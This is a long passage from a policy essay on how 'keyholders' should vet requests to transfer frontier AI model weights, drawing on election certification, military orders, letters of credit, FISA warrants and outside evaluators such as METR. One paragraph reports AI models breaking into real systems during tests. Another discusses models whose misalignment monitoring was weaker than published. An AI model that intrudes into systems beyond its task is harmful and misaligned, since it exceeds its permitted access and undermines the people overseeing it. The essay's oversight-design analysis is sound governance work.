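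A government demand can be lawful and still alarming. If a defence ministry orders a company to hand over a helpful-only copy of a model, the keyholder should check that the law gives the ministry this power, that the power covers a full copy rather than supervised access, and that the stated use is real. If the official who signed the order also issued the rule permitting it that week, the keyholder should also check whether the procedure was honest. If the request passes these checks, it is legitimate under this definition, and a keyholder who still refuses is acting on a view about what the law should allow.

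That may seem too permissive because, as Forethought notes, some steps that help a coup may not be technically illegal. The people who set up the keyholder arrangement can partly address this by listing forbidden purposes in advance, such as use against domestic political opponents. A request for one of those purposes would then not count as legitimate even if it were legal, although the keyholder might have no legal right to refuse it.

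In a real emergency, a request may be legitimate in substance and still fail the procedural checks. Suppose a fire threatens a data centre at night, and the head of operations wants to move the weights to a site that is not on the approved list while one of the required signers is unreachable. A judging keyholder also applies the procedural checks, so they cannot ignore the missing signature even if they are convinced that the fire is real. The rules need an emergency procedure, such as a substitute signer.

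Judgment still helps keyholders decide whether an emergency explains what the requester wants. A fire explains the hurry and the new destination, but not a switch to the helpful-only version or the removal of monitoring. Forethought expects leaders to face less scrutiny in a crisis, which would make a crisis a good pretext. Keyholders can sometimes meet a real emergency by consenting to less than the requester asked for. In a fire, for example, they could let the company move the encrypted files without decrypting them.

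### The chief executive's answers

The Friday request has a clear answer on authority, because the company's rules let the chief executive order transfers and the board has not reserved the decision. The other four questions remain open:

- Purpose: the file gives a contract number, but no keyholder has spoken to the customer. An official at the agency could confirm the contract, ideally on a number that the keyholder found independently.
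- Scope: a government might well need a model that refuses less. The file does not explain why it needs the helpful-only version, or why it cannot use the model on the company's existing servers until Monday.
- Safeguards: the copy would leave without the company's classifiers, and the file does not mention monitoring on the new cluster.
- Honest procedure: the infrastructure team approved the cluster that afternoon, and the colleagues who countersigned work for the chief executive. The keyholder does not know who asked for the approval or what the signers were told.

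None of these gaps proves bad faith, because a company rushing to meet a real contract could easily leave the same ones. The keyholder has until morning to fill them, and apart from the customer, almost everyone who could help reports to the chief executive.

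## Limits on discretion, and refusing only what is plainly illegitimate

A keyholder who may refuse a dishonest request can also refuse an honest one. This veto gives keyholders power over the company, though in most designs neither voters nor shareholders would have chosen them. They might use it to help a political side, to demand something in return for consent (economists call this hold-up), or to serve whoever recruited them.

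Raising the threshold to make theft harder also makes the veto easier to abuse. When every keyholder has a veto, one who wants to hold a transfer to ransom needs no allies, and a competitor who wants to freeze the company's model has to bribe only one person.

### Officials who would not certify an election

After an American election, local officials check the returns and resolve discrepancies in a process called the canvass, then certify the result. Karalunas (2025), in *Election Certification*, describes certification as a narrow act that confirms only that the steps of the canvass have taken place. The officials are therefore close to procedural keyholders, but since 2020 more than 30 of them, in nine states, have refused to certify.

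In July 2024 the commissioners of Washoe County, Nevada, voted 3–2 against certifying recounts of several primary races. Clara Andriola, who cast the deciding vote, had won one of those races by nearly 19 points. A crowd had spent hours alleging fraud, and a wealthy activist had been mocking Andriola on his blog. When the commissioners asked the county's lawyer whether they had a choice, he told them to vote their conscience. Andriola realised that evening that the advice was wrong, but it took another week and a lawsuit by a state official to reverse the vote.

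A refusal to certify election results in Cochise County, Arizona, in 2022 was closer to hold-up. The county's supervisors cited vague doubts about voting machines, but one later admitted that they were protesting the election in nearby Maricopa County, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. If a judge had not ordered them to certify, the state would have had to finish its count without Cochise's 47,000 votes.

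Some refusals had a better motive. In Iron County, Utah, voters mailed about 400 ballots on time, but a postal delay gave them late postmarks, so state law excluded them. One of the three commissioners voted against certifying because "what is legal isn't always right". The other two certified, and the county installed drop boxes before the next election.

These cases are uncommon. Protect Democracy (2024), a group that campaigns against such refusals, found them in at least 21 counties over more than three years. It acknowledged that this was a small number compared with all the counties and elections in that time.

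Courts have long held that the officials have no such choice because the duty is "ministerial", meaning the law specifies the task so exactly that it leaves them nothing to decide. Protect Democracy's *Georgia Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026) quotes an 1899 ruling that local officials "were not selected for their knowledge of law". In 1909 Oklahoma's Supreme Court warned that letting such officials investigate an election would offer "temptation and great opportunity for the commission of fraud".

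Julie Adams, a board member in Fulton County, Georgia, tested the rule after voting against certifying one primary and abstaining on another because she wanted more documents. In *Adams v. Fulton County* (Pipkin, 2025), the state's Court of Appeals held that she had to certify by the deadline. An official who discovers fraud must still certify the corrected count and report the facts to the district attorney. If an official defies a court order to certify, a Georgia court can appoint someone else to sign. A court with similar power over keyholders could lawfully bypass one who defied its order.

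In the Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022, Congress kept some discretion over counting electoral votes, but limited the grounds for objecting and spread the power among many members. *Counting electoral votes in Congress* (2022), a section of the U.S. Code, gives the vice-president, who normally presides over the count, "solely ministerial duties" and no power to settle disputes alone. Members of Congress may object on only two grounds: that a state did not lawfully certify its electors, or that an elector's vote "has not been regularly given". One senator and one representative used to be enough to force a debate. An objection now needs the support of one-fifth of each chamber, which the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* puts at about 20 senators and 87 representatives. Both chambers must then uphold it.

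A ministerial signature can also certify a wrong result. In November 2026 the election board of Lucas County, Ohio, certified totals that left out 2,567 ballots, because staff had moved the tallies to external storage while rebuilding a database and never loaded them back. The Associated Press' *U.S. election board in Ohio county with missing votes certifies updated results* (2026) reports that workers found the omission while preparing an automatic recount of a state legislative race with a 40-vote margin. The corrected count put the other candidate ahead. A board with more discretion might also have missed the error, because nothing in the totals had looked suspicious.

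Republican board members in six Colorado counties refused to certify the midterm results, partly because they could not check enough. Hausmann (2026), in *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP*, quotes David Brown of Boulder County complaining that the board had to "rely on assurances" about the security of the election system. Brown had no evidence of a fault. Another member, Robert Downey, gave no public reason, and had told people who asked about an earlier refusal, "I don't need to give you an answer". Robinson (2026), in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*, reports that the refusals had no effect because a majority of each board is enough to certify. Brown was right that nobody can verify a system they may not inspect, but someone else could inspect it, and Colorado does audit a sample of paper ballots before certification.

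The election cases are good evidence that people with a veto will sometimes use it for causes unrelated to the decision, but weaker evidence for making every keyholder procedural. Courts can treat certification as ministerial because a losing candidate can contest the result before a judge, who can still overturn it. An outsider who has never heard of a transfer of model weights cannot contest it, and no judge can recall the copy. A wrongful refusal to move weights usually delays a customer, whereas the refusal to certify in Cochise County could have left a whole county's votes uncounted.

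### Clearing AI models without published criteria

In 2026 the US government began to influence which frontier models companies could release, and when. This is an example of judgment exercised by a standard that outsiders don't know, although the government doesn't hold a key to anyone's weights and a public release is different from a transfer.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified tests by the National Security Agency and a government review of up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July.

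Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what happened next. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had already shared with the government. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration finished the written framework for its reviews in August but did not publish it.

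The government had serious reasons to act. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities and that the administration said it was balancing American leadership in AI against risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the president, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Some secrecy about tests is also defensible, because a developer that knows the exact test can train a model to pass it.

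Critics objected mainly to the lack of criteria. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer about to join OpenAI agreed with the security concerns but wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. He predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. They instead approved GPT-5.6 within weeks, before finishing the framework, so the approval was as hard to explain as a refusal would have been. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

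Other objections are also made against vetoes in general. The James Madison Institute argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might begin as safety measures and end as restrictions on speech. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, and imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk.

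Before the order, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewers from intelligence agencies, working under rules that AI companies had helped design, would not be independent. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mainly large companies have read the framework.

None of this proves that officials abused their power, but outsiders cannot tell a sound security decision from retaliation if they know neither the criteria nor the reasons. A nonprofit sued for the documents, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to produce key ones despite a September agreement.

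Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could publish the rule for deciding which models to review while keeping their tests classified. Keyholders could similarly publish their grounds for refusal without revealing whom they call to check a requester's story. They could also give the requester written reasons for a refusal, so that another body can review it.

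A stricter limit would let keyholders refuse only plainly illegitimate requests, meaning those they can see are wrong from the facts before them, without further inquiry or expert analysis. Soldiers, banks and the president of Germany already work under roughly similar rules.

### Manifestly unlawful orders

Soldiers must normally obey orders, and under American military law a soldier who disobeys one because it seems unlawful takes the risk of being wrong. The duty to obey does not cover an order to commit an obvious crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order cannot use it as a defence if they knew it was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court contains a similar rule, under which orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

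An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order after a massacre at the village of Kafr Qasim in October 1956. The border police had brought forward a curfew while many villagers were out at work, and a commander had ordered his men to shoot anyone who broke it. They killed nearly fifty people on their way home, most of whom had not heard about the change. The court convicted eight of the men. It wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying over it, so anyone whose eyes and conscience work can see that it is forbidden.

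The soldier decides first, often in seconds and under threat, and a court decides again months or years later. Nobody counts refusals, so their frequency is unknown. Some officers near Kafr Qasim who had the same order let villagers pass. At My Lai in Vietnam, in 1968, some American soldiers refused to shoot unarmed villagers, but others killed hundreds, which shows that people may not refuse even when the wrong is this plain.

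A soldier can also consider an order plainly illegal when a court does not. In 1995 Michael New, an American army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he believed the order was illegal. A court-martial convicted him, and an appeals court later confirmed that it was the judge's job to decide whether the order was lawful. A case like this would probably make other soldiers more hesitant to trust their own judgment, even when they are right.

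The rule works best when the person who receives the order can see what it will do. A soldier ordered to shoot unarmed villagers needs no further information. A pilot given only coordinates and a commander's word that they mark an ammunition store may have no way to know that the building is a school. Keyholders are more like the pilot, because copying a file is an ordinary act and any harm that follows will happen later and elsewhere.

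### Letters of credit

Banks apply a narrower exception to requests for payment. In a letter of credit, a buyer's bank promises to pay a seller who presents specified documents, such as an invoice and a shipping company's receipt for the goods. The bank must pay even if the buyer complains about the goods, so the seller can ship to a stranger abroad without depending on the buyer's honesty.

Most letters of credit follow UCP 600, a set of rules from the International Chamber of Commerce. The bank examines only the documents, not the goods, and has up to five banking days to decide whether the documents appear on their face to comply. If it refuses, it must send a single notice listing every fault, and it generally cannot raise new ones later. A bank that pays against convincing forgeries is not responsible for failing to detect them.

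UCP 600 leaves fraud to national law. In the United States, section 5-109 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers documents that appear to comply when one of them is forged or materially fraudulent, or when payment would help the seller commit a material fraud. The official comment requires that the seller have no plausible right to expect payment, so a dispute about the quality of the goods would not be enough.

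When that bar is met, the bank may refuse, but it may also pay in good faith. It must still pay if the demand comes from certain innocent parties, such as another bank that has already paid the seller without knowing about the fraud. A buyer who wants to stop the payment can ask a court, which may block it only if the buyer is more likely than not to prove the fraud and anyone a delay would hurt is protected against loss. The bank and the court can therefore each decide whether a fraud is clear enough, and the court can hear evidence that the bank is not expected to look for.

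The classic American case, *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), shows how blatant the fraud may have to be. A buyer had ordered bristles and alleged that the seller had filled the crates with cow hair and rubbish, then obtained documents describing the contents as bristles. The court held that it could stop the payment if the allegation was true. The bank would have found nothing wrong with the documents, but the case reached a judge because the buyer had a reason to investigate and discovered the problem before the bank paid.

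Banks commonly refuse payment over paperwork. The introduction to UCP 600 cites surveys in which banks rejected about 70% of presentations the first time because of discrepancies. Most still end in payment, because the seller corrects the documents or the buyer waives the discrepancies. Refusals for fraud are much rarer, though there is no good count. A bank that wrongly refuses can owe damages and lose its reputation for keeping promises, so it has good reason to pay and leave the buyer to go to court.

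The high rate of discrepancies also weakens the case for procedural keyholders. If the market price of the goods falls, a buyer can refuse to waive a trivial misspelling in order to escape the contract or demand a discount. A rule without discretion therefore still allows hold-up if honest people often get the paperwork wrong. A request file for model weights should be simple enough for an honest engineer to complete correctly.

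Banks can keep the fraud exception narrow because a mistaken payment loses only money, which the buyer can sue to recover. A developer cannot use a lawsuit to eliminate a copy of its weights. The buyer in a letter of credit will also look for fraud because they stand to lose money. Nobody has that role in a transfer of weights unless the rules assign it, for example by requiring that an independent director be notified and given time to object.

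### The German president's signature

Under Article 82 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the federal president signs laws that parliament has passed "in accordance with" the Basic Law's provisions. Lawyers agree that the president may check how a law was passed, including whether the federal parliament had the power to pass it and whether the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, gave any required consent.

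Some argue that the German president may also check a law's content, because the president swears an oath to uphold the Basic Law and a law that violates basic rights is not in accordance with it. Opponents reply that Germany has a Constitutional Court for this purpose, and that voters do not directly elect the president. In practice, presidents have claimed the power but limited it to violations that are evident or beyond doubt.

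Germany's president decides whether a constitutional violation is evident, with advice from staff lawyers and no fixed deadline. Parliament can challenge a refusal in the Constitutional Court. Between 1949 and 2006, presidents refused to sign eight laws out of more than 6,000, mostly over procedure or federal powers. In 1991 Richard von Weizsäcker refused a law that would have handed air traffic control to a privately organised company, because he read the Basic Law as requiring the state to run it. To go ahead with the policy, the government had to change the Basic Law openly and with a two-thirds majority. Parliament passed the amendment the next year, along with a new version of the law.

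Presidents have also signed laws that the Constitutional Court later struck down. In 2002 an immigration law passed the Bundesrat only because its presiding officer counted Brandenburg's votes as a yes after two of the state's ministers had given opposite answers. President Johannes Rau criticised the conduct of the vote but signed the law because he thought it was open to doubt whether the vote had breached the constitution. The court voided the law that December. In 2005 President Horst Köhler publicly expressed serious doubts about a law that let the armed forces shoot down hijacked airliners, but he signed it. The court struck down that power a year later.

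Rau's decision shows the risk of letting keyholders refuse only for plain faults of procedure. The dispute was over how officials had counted one state's votes, in public and on camera, yet a president with expert lawyers still found it too contestable to call the fault evident. His restraint did little harm because the court corrected it before the law took effect. Keyholders who sign despite doubts, as Köhler did, would have no court to correct a mistake once the weights have left.

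### The careful wrongdoer

A person who plans to misuse model weights can prepare for this standard much as they would for a fixed checklist. A careful chief executive who wants to spy on political opponents will name a real agency, cite a real contract and ask for a little more than it covers. They can also spread the plan over several months, first opening a new cluster, then copying an ordinary model to it, then replacing that model with the helpful-only version "for testing". A rule against plainly illegitimate requests mostly catches people who are careless, rushed or so sure of their power that they do not bother to lie.

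The rule is still useful because, to get past it, the chief executive has to put a false purpose in writing and probably find other people to support it. Each of them may refuse or tell someone else, and the written record will be evidence later. Some attempts to seize power are also improvised, and a leader who has just lost a board vote may not have time to invent a convincing purpose.

The rule also reduces abuse of the veto. A keyholder who has to point to a specific wrong, visible in the file, cannot easily refuse for money or out of general dislike of the company. Some abuse will remain, because partisans can convince themselves that something disputed is obvious. Many of the officials who refused to certify elections seem to have been quite sure that fraud had occurred. Someone else should therefore review refusals, and the weights should stay where they are during the review, because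 a transfer, unlike most delays, cannot be remedied.

### The Friday request under this standard

Keyholders who may refuse only what is plainly illegitimate would have to consent to the chief executive's request, because it passes every formal check and they could not rule out innocent explanations for its suspicious features without investigating. Similarly, a soldier applying the "black flag" test would not find the request manifestly unlawful, and a bank would find that the documents comply. A keyholder who followed Köhler's example would consent, record serious doubts, and might be proved right only after the copy had left.

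Small changes to the facts would change the answer. The keyholders should refuse if the file lists surveillance of the chief executive's critics as the purpose, if the agency has already told one of them that no such contract exists, or if the chief executive asks them to hide the transfer from the board. They need no expertise to recognize the wrong in any of these cases.

The arrangement's designers can make more wrongs visible by deciding what the file must contain. For example, if they require direct confirmation from the customer and it is missing on Friday evening, the fault is visible and the request fails at once.

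## Information: what a keyholder must see, and who controls it

The person who wants the weights usually writes most of the request file, so a keyholder who reads nothing else is judging the requester's account. American judges who approve secret wiretaps have the same problem, and government auditors have checked some of the files the judges relied on.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

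Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether the government may wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists in the United States. The court works in secret and normally hears only from the government. The target does not know about the application, so nobody at the hearing has a reason to dispute it.

Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that it had rejected only 21 applications in roughly 40 years. The latest figures differ greatly depending on whether they cover final or proposed applications. In 2025, the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all of them, modifying eight (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). But the government has to submit a proposed version at least a week earlier, and the court can raise questions about it. Of 257 proposed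 applications that year, including those for physical searches, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

Of the proposals, 39% changed or failed. This figure overstates how often the judges disagreed with the government, because the government can also revise a draft for its own reasons. Still, a near-total approval rate can conceal real scrutiny, so anyone auditing keyholders should count the requests that requesters changed or withdrew after a keyholder questioned them.

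The court bases its questions on what the government has written, which was the weakness in the case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI applied four times to wiretap Page as a suspected Russian agent, and a different judge approved each application. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, seven in the first and ten more in the renewals.

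The FBI had not told the court that Page had once been an approved CIA contact and had reported to the agency some of the Russian contacts that the FBI cited against him in the application. In January 2017, agents interviewed the main source behind a dossier they had relied on, and the source contradicted parts of it. The FBI left these contradictions out of the next two renewals. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it described Page as "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to doing so.

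The inspector general found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the wiretap, but he was not satisfied with the agents' explanations for the errors. The department later conceded that at least the last two applications lacked sufficient grounds.

Since 2001, the FBI's procedure for preventing mistakes had required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. To find out whether the Page case was unusual, the inspector general examined 29 other applications. By March 2020 his auditors had learned that the file was missing for four of them and had found problems in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application. In their final report in 2021, they counted more than 400 failures to follow the procedure. The department did its own review of the 29 applications and found 209 errors, four of which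 it judged material.

Those last figures are fairly reassuring, since most of the errors would not have misled a judge. But the auditors' first check compared each application only with its supporting file, so it could not reveal facts the agents had left out, and such omissions caused much of the harm in the Page case.

Since 2015 the court has also been able to appoint outside advisers with security clearances, and their advice has changed some of the rules it enforces. In 2018 advisers argued that the FBI was keeping inadequate records when it searched intercepted communications for information about Americans. The court agreed, a higher court largely upheld its decision, and the FBI began recording such searches and writing down a reason before opening the contents. After the Page report, the court appointed the former Justice Department official David Kris, who told it that the FBI's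 proposed reforms were insufficient. The court then ordered further reforms, including a ban on staff preparing applications while under disciplinary or criminal review for their work on earlier ones.

The advisers have had much less effect on the accuracy of the facts presented in individual cases. Judges rarely appoint one for a single wiretap, and an adviser in the Page case would have read the same misleading application unless the court had also opened the FBI's own records. A second expert reader in a keyholder arrangement would likewise depend on what the requester submits, unless that reader could also see the underlying records.

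In some ways the judges were better placed than a keyholder would be. Agents swear to the facts in an application, and a judge can punish someone who lies to the court. A wiretap order against an American also lasts at most 90 days, so the FBI had to return to the court three times, and each time it could have corrected the file. A keyholder who consents to a copy of the weights has no later renewal at which the file could be corrected.

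### What the signers saw at Bybit

Keyholders can receive a false account from an honest requester if someone has tampered with the channel that carries it. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind. The FBI attributed it to North Korea.

Bybit's threshold rule required several authorised people to sign each transfer. The signers, including the chief executive, approved what their screens showed as a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the funds. Forensic investigators traced the deception to an outside wallet provider's web interface, which the thieves had altered after compromising a developer's computer. The investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

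All the signatures were authentic, and another signer using the same web page would probably have seen the same false transfer. Many signers of cryptocurrency transactions also use a hardware device that displays what they are about to sign, but at the time these devices often showed complicated transactions as strings of code that few people could interpret.

Keyholders for model weights should therefore check what their signature will do, using equipment and software that the requester does not supply. A keyholder's own device could read the authorisation and display it in plain words, such as "full copy, helpful-only version, to this cluster". This matters more for weights than it did at Bybit, where the thieves were outsiders. The requester may be the AI company's chief executive, and if the company provides the keyholders' screens, it controls what they see.

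A signer can learn less this way about a transfer of model weights than about a cryptocurrency transaction. A cryptocurrency transaction contains complete instructions, so someone with the right tools can tell exactly where the money will go. An authorisation to copy weights can identify the file and the destination, but not what the recipient will do with the model.

### What outside evaluators could see

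AI companies already show some confidential files to outsiders. The main example is METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and their risks. Its reviewers cannot block anything, but like a keyholder, they have had to judge a company from evidence the company chose.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A keyholder deciding whether a copy of the weights would be safe under the same monitoring could have reached a different decision after seeing the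 omitted examples.

A summary can also mislead by leaving out uncertainty. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and added that the figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR, which had access to the private figures, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

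A file prepared honestly can still contain mistakes. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had summarised a staff survey by counting a missing answer as a "no". METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It ended up agreeing because evidence from outside the company's file supported the conclusion, namely METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research.

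Preparing a file for an outsider can turn up problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

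In all these cases the company decided how much the outsiders could see. It can also decide to show them nothing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. In October, however, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Someone with this access can look for facts that nobody put in the file. Keyholders would not need this access all the time, but they would benefit from being able to call someone who has it.

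### Approving the computation itself

Keyholders can rely less on the requester's word if they approve a particular use of the weights and the hardware proves that the weights were used for nothing else. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial of this by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The trial used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator.

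1. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code for putting them to the model.
2. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the weights.
3. Each side could approve or deny every computation, which made this a 2-of-2 threshold.
4. The enclave ran the test and produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved.

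The test took less than two hours once the model and questions were in place. It involved nothing secret, because the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were also public. Beers and Toner expect the largest models to require significant engineering work, but they consider the basic research problems solved.

For a narrow job such as a safety test, keyholders could approve the code and never release a copy of the weights. The certificates would give them better evidence than any statement in a request file. Certificates would be much less useful for a government customer who wants a general assistant, because the approved code would accept whatever users typed, and the certificate would be equally valid whether they asked for a translation or a plan to rig an election. Someone also has to understand the code before approving it.

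### A request file for model weights

A good request file requires the requester to state checkable facts and pairs as many of them as possible with a source the requester does not control. Roughly, a requester controls a source if they could change its contents by giving an order. A chief executive making a request could order the infrastructure team to change its list of approved clusters, but could not order a customer to change its own copy of the contract.

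The file needs at least the eight items below. The last column shows them for the chief executive's Friday-evening request. The company's existing form was filled in completely, but it had no fields for several of these items.

| Item | Source outside the requester's control | The Friday request |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with a fingerprint of the exact weights | A register that an outside custodian keeps | Helpful-only version of the strongest model; the keyholder can match the fingerprint if such a register exists |
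| Destination: who runs it, where it is and how large it is | The data centre's operator, and signed evidence from the hardware | A new cluster that the company's own staff approved that afternoon |
| Purpose, and why it needs a full copy | An official at the customer, through a contact the keyholder found | An urgent government contract, with a number but no confirmation |
| People who will use or administer the copy, and people who approved the request | The customer's staff list, and separate calls to the approvers | Names of the signers only |
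| Duration, and how anyone will check deletion | The contract's end date, from the customer | The form does not ask |
| Safeguards that will apply to the copy | Signed evidence of the software on the cluster, or an outside evaluator | No mention of monitoring, and no classifiers |
| Objections, including anyone who declined to sign | A confidential line from staff to the keyholders | The form does not ask |
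| Earlier requests, and anything left out of this file | The custodian's log | The form does not ask |

The fingerprint shows which file would move, but the keyholder still has to trust whoever recorded that this file is the helpful-only version. An outside evaluator could test the model before the custodian registers it, so that nobody has to test it at short notice. Deletion is harder to check because hardware evidence can show that a particular machine has wiped its copy, but cannot rule out another copy elsewhere.

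Objections are on the list because a person who objected often knows what the file omits. A requester has little reason to report objections, so staff need a way to reach the keyholders directly. A cautious company will have a few objections to almost every sensitive transfer, and an objection does not prove anything by itself. The keyholder should find out what the objector knew and whether anyone answered the objection.

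The final item is adapted from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and states that no redacted material was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. A requester could sign a similar statement about material left out of the file. This would not stop a requester from lying, but anyone who left out important material without noting it would have signed a false statement.

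The most useful thing a keyholder could do on Friday evening is call the customer. If an official confirms the contract but says it provides for supervised access, the request fails because it exceeds the contract's scope, whatever the chief executive intended. If the official confirms that the agency needs a full helpful-only copy by morning, the request looks much better, though the keyholder should still ask about monitoring. The most likely result is probably that a duty officer refuses to discuss a contract with a stranger. To avoid this, the company and the customer have to name a contact for keyholders when they sign the contract and authorize that person to discuss it.

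Even a good outside source can fail, because a chief executive planning a coup might have an ally in the agency who would confirm anything. Asking a second office, such as the one that pays for the contract, makes a false confirmation harder to arrange. The keyholder can also check the size of the cluster with the data centre's operator, who knows how much power it draws.

### The cost of telling outsiders

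Every outsider who sees a request file gives spies another target. METR (2026) reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A group of five keyholders, some of them individuals working from home, would probably be easier to attack than METR.

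The file would be valuable to a thief because it describes where a full copy of the weights is going, when it will move and who will look after it. It could also reveal an unreleased model or a secret customer. The company can reduce these risks by showing the file only on dedicated devices and deleting it from them after the decision, while the custodian keeps a sealed copy for later review. Keyholders do not need to see the company's research methods, which it most wants to hide from competitors.

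Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) out of concern about competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Keyholders should have a similar right to put on record that they consented or refused without seeing something they had asked for.

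The House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026 but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a good reason for not publishing something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

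Byrne's distinction also applies to keyholders. Commercial secrecy is a strong argument against publishing request files, but a weak one against showing them to five people under a duty of confidence, especially since Anthropic has already shown METR far more than a transfer request would contain. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. If the files stay secret indefinitely, outsiders cannot learn whether the keyholders ask good questions. Publishing the files after a few years, with the sensitive parts removed, would help.

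A classified contract is harder to deal with, because the company may not be allowed to tell keyholders without a security clearance that the contract exists. Under a 3-of-5 rule, at least three keyholders would need clearances for the group to make an informed decision to release the weights. If only one has a clearance, the other two who consent are relying on that person's judgment instead of exercising their own.

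## Expertise and time

A keyholder with an honest and complete request file still has to understand it, and needs enough time to do so. The chief executive's Friday request raises questions from at least four fields:

- Security engineering: who could copy the weights from the new cluster, and would anyone notice?
- Model capabilities: what would the helpful-only version do that the ordinary one refuses?
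- Corporate authority: could the people who signed lawfully do so?
- Law: do export controls limit who may receive a copy?

Few people could answer all of these. A company can appoint keyholders with different specialities, but then a specialist can be outvoted. Suppose only the security engineer on a 3-of-5 panel can see that the cluster is unsafe. The engineer needs two colleagues to refuse as well, and has to persuade them of a danger they can't check for themselves. The colleagues could agree always to defer to the specialist, but then one person decides each technical point.

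### Search warrants in Utah

A keyholder who exercises judgment would do something close to what American judges do when police apply for a search warrant. Police generally need a warrant to search a home or a phone. An officer swears to a written account of the facts, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, roughly a fair chance that the search will find evidence of a crime. The judge normally hears only the officer's side and may be on call at night.

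The best measurements of this work come from Utah. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that police sent to about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's electronic system records to the second when an officer submits an application, when a judge first opens it and when the judge decides.

Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, after officers revised and resubmitted some of them. Maximo Langer, reviewing the study for Jotwell, notes that counting the applications that officers withdrew lowers the rates to 90% and 97%.

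The median review took three minutes, and judges approved about one application in ten within sixty seconds. The recorded time also covers preparing the warrant, so the judges may have spent less time reading. Electronic filing probably doesn't explain the short reviews, because researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings for a 1985 study found a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

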